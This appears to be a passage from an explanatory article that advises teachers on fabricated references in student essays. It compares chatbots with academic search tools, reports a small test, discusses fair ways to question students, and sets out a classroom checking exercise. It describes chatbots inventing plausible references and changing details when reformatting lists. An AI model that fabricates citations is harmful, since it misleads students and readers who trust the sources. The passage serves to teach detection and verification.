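Academic search tools such as Elicit, Consensus and Undermind, which Tay compares with ordinary chatbots, are a better choice for students who want help finding literature. In a typical design, the tool fetches records of real papers and labels each one, for example R1 or R2. The model writes its answer using those labels. Ordinary code then checks that every label belongs to a fetched paper, and has the model rewrite the answer if one doesn't. The code adds the references only after this check, so the model never composes an author's name or a page number.

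Tay tested 100 references from Consensus and Undermind and found no fabricated ones. The test was small and informal, but the tools' design makes the result believable. That design cannot prevent the model from misreading a real paper, and a false record in the index would pass the check.

The riskiest approach is to write a claim first and then ask a chatbot for a reference to support it. A chatbot can also introduce errors when it puts a reference list into a new style, because it generates each entry again and may change a digit, so students should compare the result with the original. A reference manager avoids this problem by storing publication details and formatting them by fixed rules, although it will reproduce any mistake in those details.

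Keeping a copy of each source and noting page numbers while reading saves time later. Students sometimes want to cite a study they know only from another author's description. According to UVic Libraries' guide, they can do this honestly by naming the original in the text, adding "as cited in" with the work they read, and putting only that work in the reference list.

### What an untraceable reference proves

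A reference that a teacher can't trace is itself a fault in the essay, because readers can't check the claim attached to it. It doesn't prove that the student used AI or meant to deceive anyone.

A real work can easily look false. In Tay's test, the checking program flagged 7 of the 100 references as particularly suspicious, but all seven were real. Some had no DOI, so the program could search only by title. Others listed a different first author or an earlier version of the title, and one gave "Cite Unseen" as "Unseen". Another 14 had smaller errors, mostly in the year or journal name. Students can pick up such errors by copying a reference from Google Scholar, and published papers also contain many of them. Local reports, older books and works in other languages may not appear in the databases.

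Several faults together are much stronger evidence than one. If an essay cites three articles that can't be found in the real journals it names, and the links lead to unrelated work, a chatbot is the most likely source. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University and Google DeepMind, said the similar references in Alaska were "exactly the type of pattern" one sees with AI.

Plagiarism Today argues that fabrication is almost always deliberate. That may be true of people who make up a source themselves, but a student can copy an invented reference from a chatbot believing it is real. The student is still at fault for citing something without opening it, and a teacher can mark the essay down for that without determining whether the student used AI.

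Before speaking to the student, the teacher should do the first two steps in at least two databases and write down where they searched. A private, neutral opening works best: "I couldn't find this article. Can you show me where you found it?" A student who has made an honest mistake can answer easily, and one who hasn't opened the source has a chance to admit it. Teachers can encourage such admissions by saying in advance that a prompt correction will count in a student's favour.

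The student may need a day or two to find the source. If it turns up, the student corrects the reference and shows the teacher the passage. If it doesn't, the teacher can ask for notes and earlier drafts, and ask how the reference got into the essay. In group work, someone else may have added it, much as Burke and Goodnough believe happened with their report. Asking a chatbot whether the reference is real won't help, because its answer comes from the same process that may have invented the reference.

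Checking two references from every essay is fairer than checking only the essays of students a teacher already suspects. It also gives the whole class a reason to open their sources.

### A classroom exercise

This exercise takes about 45 minutes and doesn't require a chatbot. The teacher prepares six references. Three are invented examples from the UVic guide, such as "Schoolyard games" and "Counting rabbits and other Victoria pastimes", which the guide attributes to the real magazine *Canadian Geographic*. Two are real works that the class can open. The sixth is also real, but the teacher has changed its year. The guide doesn't mark which of its examples are invented, so the teacher has to check them beforehand.

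Students work in pairs for 20 minutes. They mark each reference "found", "found with an error" or "not found", and record every place they searched. The teacher then asks each pair how sure they are that the missing works don't exist. A pair that tried only Google Scholar should be less sure that a film doesn't exist than a pair that also searched the National Film Board's catalogue. At the end of this part, the teacher shows the class the warning on the guide's first page.

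For the second part, everyone opens one of the real works, preferably a short article. The teacher hands out three sentences that cite it. One describes the article accurately, one contains a quotation that isn't in it, and one overstates its findings. Students have to identify which is which and point to the passage that supports their answer. Searching for the quoted words quickly exposes the false quotation, but students have to read the article to catch the exaggerated claim.
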